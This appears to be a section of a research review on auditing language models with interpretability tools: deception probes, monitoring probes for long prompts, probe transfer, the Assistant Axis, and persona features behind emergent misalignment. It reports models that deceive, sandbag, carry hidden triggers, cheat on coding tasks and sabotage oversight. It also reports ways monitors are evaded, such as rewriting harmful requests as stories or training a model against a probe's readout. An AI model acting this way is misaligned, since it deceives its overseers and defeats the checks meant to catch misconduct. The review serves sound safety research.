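Suppose that 10% of models of some kind have a hidden motive, that an audit finds it 15% of the time and that there are no false alarms. If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden motive is

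(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

The audit has lowered the chance of a hidden motive only from 10% to 8.6%, which offers little reassurance. A complete account of the model's computation would in principle do much better, because it would include any motive the model had.

Written descriptions may also be unable to capture some causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a secret trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. An NLA also doesn't show which part of an activation led to a given description, or what procedure the model followed. Researchers who use one language model to describe another have two systems they don't fully understand. In the case of the 491, they had to check the description with an attribution graph, which came from the more ambitious programme.

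Supporters of basic research can add that its benefits are hard to predict. If a partial map of a network has little practical use but a nearly complete one would be very useful, proxy tasks will undervalue the work until it is almost finished. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers can easily fool themselves without measurable results. Their own experience with SAEs supports this. They also want research to produce benefits within about ten years, and they especially value results that would arrive in time if very capable AI is only two to five years away. Someone who expects to have much more time has less reason to abandon a slow but thorough approach.

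I think the DeepMind team has the better argument about where most effort should go for now. Researchers couldn't fully describe even Anthropic's one-layer model, and the successes with production models came from combining partial understanding with ordinary investigation. The team still considers complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. For that judgement to be fair, some of the tasks should require auditors to recognise a model with nothing wrong with it. An auditing game that mixed clean and flawed models, without telling the auditors how many there were of each, would be a good start.

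## How far do the explanations carry over to new inputs, models and behaviours?

Auditors have to use tools that researchers built on particular texts, for a particular model and a particular problem. Any of these can change. Prompts get longer or come from people who are trying to hide something, developers replace models, and a new model may misbehave in a way nobody has seen before. A tool that still works after one of these changes may fail after another, so each kind of change needs its own tests.

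### Deception probes on unfamiliar scenarios

A lie detector would be most valuable in situations its makers didn't foresee. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the same design on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training pair contains the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but one system prompt calls the assistant honest and the other calls it deceptive. The probe's input is only the activations on the fact. Since the fact is identical in both cases, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the system prompt.

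Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy. They compared five probe designs for each target, and the table gives the best AUROC in each setting:

| Target | Data like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar) |
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
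| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The two deception results differ so much because the test sets distinguish honest from deceptive examples in different ways. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same question and answer, and only the system prompt makes the answer a lie. In Roleplaying, a character has a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive examples share a system prompt but have different answers. A probe that had learned to detect a system prompt favouring deception would therefore do well on AI Liar but be little use on Roleplaying, where both kinds of example contain that prompt.

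Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model represents deception more clearly. But size may not explain the whole gap. In earlier measurements they cite, a high-stakes probe's score rose only from 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Deception probes' scores could depend more on size, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't run their own procedure on a larger model.

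A probe can also fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Roleplaying, again with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two test sets about a simulated trader who may lie about using inside information, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging. They then trained new probes on the test sets, using only the 100 directions along which the Roleplaying activations varied most. These probes reached at least 0.936 on the trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The original probe had therefore picked a direction that worked for Roleplaying but less well on the test sets.

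To find out whether a better choice was possible, they limited the probe to a few of the 100 directions but still fitted its weights on Roleplaying alone:

| Test set | All activations | Directions chosen from descriptions | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper bound, because choosing directions that way requires labelled examples of the new problem. For the middle column, which needed no such labels, a language model described each direction from the examples at its two extremes and judged whether the contrast would hold for other kinds of deception. The directions that the original probe relied on most seemed to track surface features of the role-play. Using written descriptions this way is promising, although it helped much less with sandbagging, the set least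 like the training data.

A direction's causal effects may carry over even less well than its detection scores. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model towards "high stakes" with a difference-of-means vector, and another language model rated how strongly the replies showed the behaviour. Steering raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5 out of 10 on prompts like the training data, but only from 1.7 to 2.4 on real conversations. When the researchers asked the steered model whether those same conversations were high-stakes, however, its answers shifted by more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples.

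### What counts as deception?

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labels for deception are often wrong. The main safety concern is strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. But a false statement in a transcript may be the result of something much simpler.

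A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim concerning what Alice believes. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be trying to mislead its owner, or it could have learned that whining opens doors. The same doubt has been raised about Anthropic's sleeper agents, since a trained reflex could explain their behaviour. To distinguish an attempt to mislead from a trained reflex, researchers would have to change what the other person appears to believe and see whether the model changes its approach.

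Role-play is a more common problem. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that every document was safe, and also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When Gemini was shown such prompts and asked who would write them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

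A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it kept saying so when questioned and stopped only under strong pressure. It gave up the claim much more easily when it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. A model can therefore contradict what it says elsewhere without lying.

These doubts make both high and low scores hard to interpret. A probe could score 0.964 on Roleplaying by detecting that the model is playing a liar, and another could score badly because it correctly finds that a model playing a role has no intent to deceive. Labelling responses using the model's written reasoning helps with current models, but any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled as honest. A probe trained on such labels might detect only talk about deceiving.

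Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough trustworthy examples of strategic deception to check whether probes trained on simple lies also work on it. They don't claim that the probes will fail. Detecting only statements that a model represents as false is easier, but role-play and changeable beliefs complicate that too.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Requests for help with cyberattacks are easier to label, and Google DeepMind had to detect them in real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, the researchers hid a harmful request among whole code repositories. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

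| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weights over the whole prompt | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest value of a running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Learned weights in 10-token windows, then the highest | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned weights over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

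A plain average dilutes the request, as it did in Anthropic's earlier comparison. Learned weights let the probe concentrate on suspicious tokens, but the weights must add up to one, so a very large number of harmless tokens can still take most of the total. Taking the highest value avoids this, but a long prompt has many more positions where a false alarm can occur. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000. Real positions aren't independent, but the same effect explains why the probe with the running average caught nearly all the long attacks but wrongly flagged more than an eighth of the harmless prompts. The windowed design, which Google DeepMind selected for further experiments, did much better on the two measures combined. Training on long prompts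 worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The windowed probe worked on long inputs but often missed disguised requests. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%, so the disguise made the requests harder to detect in general, but it reduced the probe's performance more. The probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, even though its training data had included attacks of that kind.

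Explanations carry over better when the input changes less. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe for binding errors, in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt go together. The researchers fitted the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material. After each change, the probe was still a better guide to errors than the model's confidence in all six models. When the researchers combined two changes, this held in five of the six.

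### Reusing a tool after the model changes

Developers often build several models from the same base model, so a probe trained on the base would save work if it also worked on the successors. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by training the base on text written by its stronger model, R1.

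The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the source of the training prompts, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. For the XSTest scores, Tsatsos tested each probe only on prompt types absent from its training data.

The loss is so small because, when the direction between the two classes turns by an angle *θ*, an unchanged probe still measures a share cos *θ* of the distance between them. At 35 degrees, that share is 82%. If safe prompts scored 0 in the base model and unsafe ones scored 10, the unsafe ones would score 8.2 in the successor and still rank above all the safe ones. The distilled models kept more of the separation than this, 88–98%.

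A fixed threshold transfers less well, however. A monitor that raised an alarm at a score of 9 would catch every unsafe prompt in the base model and none in the successor. Anyone reusing a probe would be wise to recalibrate its threshold on the new model.

A probe can also transfer to new inputs while relying partly on superficial cues. XSTest pairs harmful questions with harmless ones that use the same words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. The probes clearly beat a text-only classifier on XSTest, but their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on the independent set. They also flagged 29–42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were partly detecting harmful-sounding language, as a keyword filter would.

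Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model can also work on its chat version, with exceptions. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues, who used an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct activations in the chat version. The chat model kept 98.85% of its predictive performance, compared with 99.01% when the SAE was trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly on a small Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that many features stay relevant in chat models but become active in different patterns. A feature's old label could therefore be misleading even where reconstruction is good, so researchers should check labels on the new model.

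Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study this carefully. They typically train an NLA on an early snapshot of a Claude model, and it also appears to work on the pretrained model. Measuring reconstruction and false claims on each version would show how much accuracy the NLA loses in transfer. An NLA from an earlier snapshot could have an advantage, because its verbaliser can't draw on anything the target learned later, but it might be unable to describe a concept that only the newer model has learned.

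Moving a direction between models that don't share a base is much harder. Anthropic's sleeper-agent directions worked across agents that had different hidden goals but the same base model, but they didn't work across different base models. This is unsurprising, because nothing forces separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a way around this. The method represents an activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of anchor texts, instead of by its raw numbers. Suppose model A represents a French anchor as (1, 0) and a legal anchor as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A French contract might be (0.71, 0.71) in A and (−0.71, 0.71) in B. The raw numbers differ, but in both models the contract has a similarity of 0.71 to each anchor. A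 probe that takes these similarities as input can work on either model.

In one set of tests, the portable probes scored 77.9 on average, and ordinary probes scored 78.3. Results were uneven when the data changed as well as the model. Between two collections of maths problems, the portable probe scored 7.4 points higher than an ordinary probe that had stayed on one model, but transfer between two collections of safety data was unreliable.

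### The Assistant Axis in three models

Even if a direction's numbers don't transfer, the same procedure might find the same concept in each model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this on the character that a chat model normally plays, using the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering 240 questions. For every role that a model played well enough, they averaged its activations over the responses, then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

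In all three models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama), the most important direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the normal assistant close to these roles. The roles' positions along this direction had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The match was weaker on the second direction, where Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89 but neither had more than 0.61 with Gemma. On the third, Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two.

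Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the normal assistant minus the average across the roles. The axis carried over between the three models more reliably than the exact behaviour it produced. Steering away from the assistant made all three more likely to adopt another identity, but Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma tended to adopt non-human identities, and Llama did both.

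The axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. The researchers found almost the same main directions in Gemma's base model as in its chat model, but the base model was reading answers that the chat model had written, so the text could account for much of the similarity. The steering test is more persuasive, because base models steered along the chat models' axis described helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and spiritual callings less often.

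Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* only when its projection onto the axis *v* falls below a threshold *τ*:

*h* → *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

With *v* of length 1 and *τ* = 2, a projection of −1 rises to 2, while a projection of 5 stays the same. On Qwen and Llama, the method reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But the researchers had to choose the layers separately for each model, and they selected the settings partly based on their results on these tests. A developer with a new model could reuse the method but would have to recalibrate it.

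### From bad car advice to a toxic persona

The behaviour can also be new. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

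Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the link between the training and the misconduct. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pretraining text. They then found the 1,000 features that had strengthened most during the bad training and steered with each one. Strengthening any of ten features made the original model misbehave, and weakening any of them reduced misconduct in the retrained models. Both effects were strong.

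The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. Strengthening one of these characters is an easy way to produce bad car advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. This would explain why training on one subject affects the model's answers on others, whereas saying only that the model learned to give bad car advice would not.

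The explanation has some support in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

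In the studies so far, researchers detected behaviour they already knew about rather than predicting it before anyone had observed it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. But they had picked the feature by studying misaligned models of the same kind, which explains part of that success.

### Forecasts before the behaviour appears

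Wang and colleagues came closer to forecasting misbehaviour when they mixed good and bad training examples. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly stronger, although the models' misalignment score was still zero. The models began to misbehave once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. A developer who saw the feature rise would have had a reason to inspect the data early. The rise at 5% was a correct warning about what a higher share of bad examples would do, but it was a false alarm if taken as a prediction that this particular model would misbehave on those tests.

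The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it turned out to be more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature had signalled misconduct that the test it came from missed, which is better evidence that it can be useful beyond the original problem.

In Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues try to forecast how training will change a model's character. They start with a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and a short description of it. A language model then writes system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, as well as suitable questions. The researchers collect the target model's answers, keep those that clearly show or clearly lack the trait, and take the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the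 trait's direction. Lu and colleagues used a similar method to build their role vectors.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned small open models on many datasets, some of which contained flawed answers and no obvious sign of the trait. They measured how far each model's activations had moved along the vector, and the size of the shift correlated strongly with the change in the trait when they tested the model's answers. This still requires training the model first. To screen data beforehand, they compared the answers in a dataset with the answers that the untrained model would give to the same prompts:

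expected push = average projection of the dataset's answers − average projection of the model's own answers

If the dataset's answers had an average projection of 3.0 onto the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers averaged 0.5, the difference would be 2.5, and training would probably make the model more sycophantic. A high projection alone would be less informative, because a model that already answers that way has little to learn from the data. Developers can also use the difference to find individual examples to remove. They can predict these changes before training begins, but only for traits that someone has thought to name.

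They also added the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trained on the flawed data, then removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights. The finished models showed less of the trait, and adding the vector during training harmed their general ability less than steering them away from the trait afterwards. A developer who used this method would need other ways to check the result. Training a model against a readout can make the readout less reliable, because the model may learn to change the reading without changing the behaviour.

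Forecasts within a conversation are weaker. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma a role and a harmless question, then followed up with a harmful request. The first answer's position on the Assistant Axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15–27% of the variation. Models close to the assistant end seldom gave harmful answers, but farther away, harmfulness depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon was more harmful. In longer simulated conversations, the models drifted from the assistant most when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest message predicted the model's position well but predicted poorly how far it would move from its previous one.

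There is even less evidence for behaviours that nobody has named. Wang and colleagues tried comparing feature strengths on the training data alone, without the questions that reveal emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most, so an auditor could have found them by reading 100 labels. But the researchers could show which of the 100 features mattered only by testing for a behaviour they already knew. They also acknowledge that their case was favourable, because the extra training was short and narrow and the misaligned behaviour was easy to reproduce.
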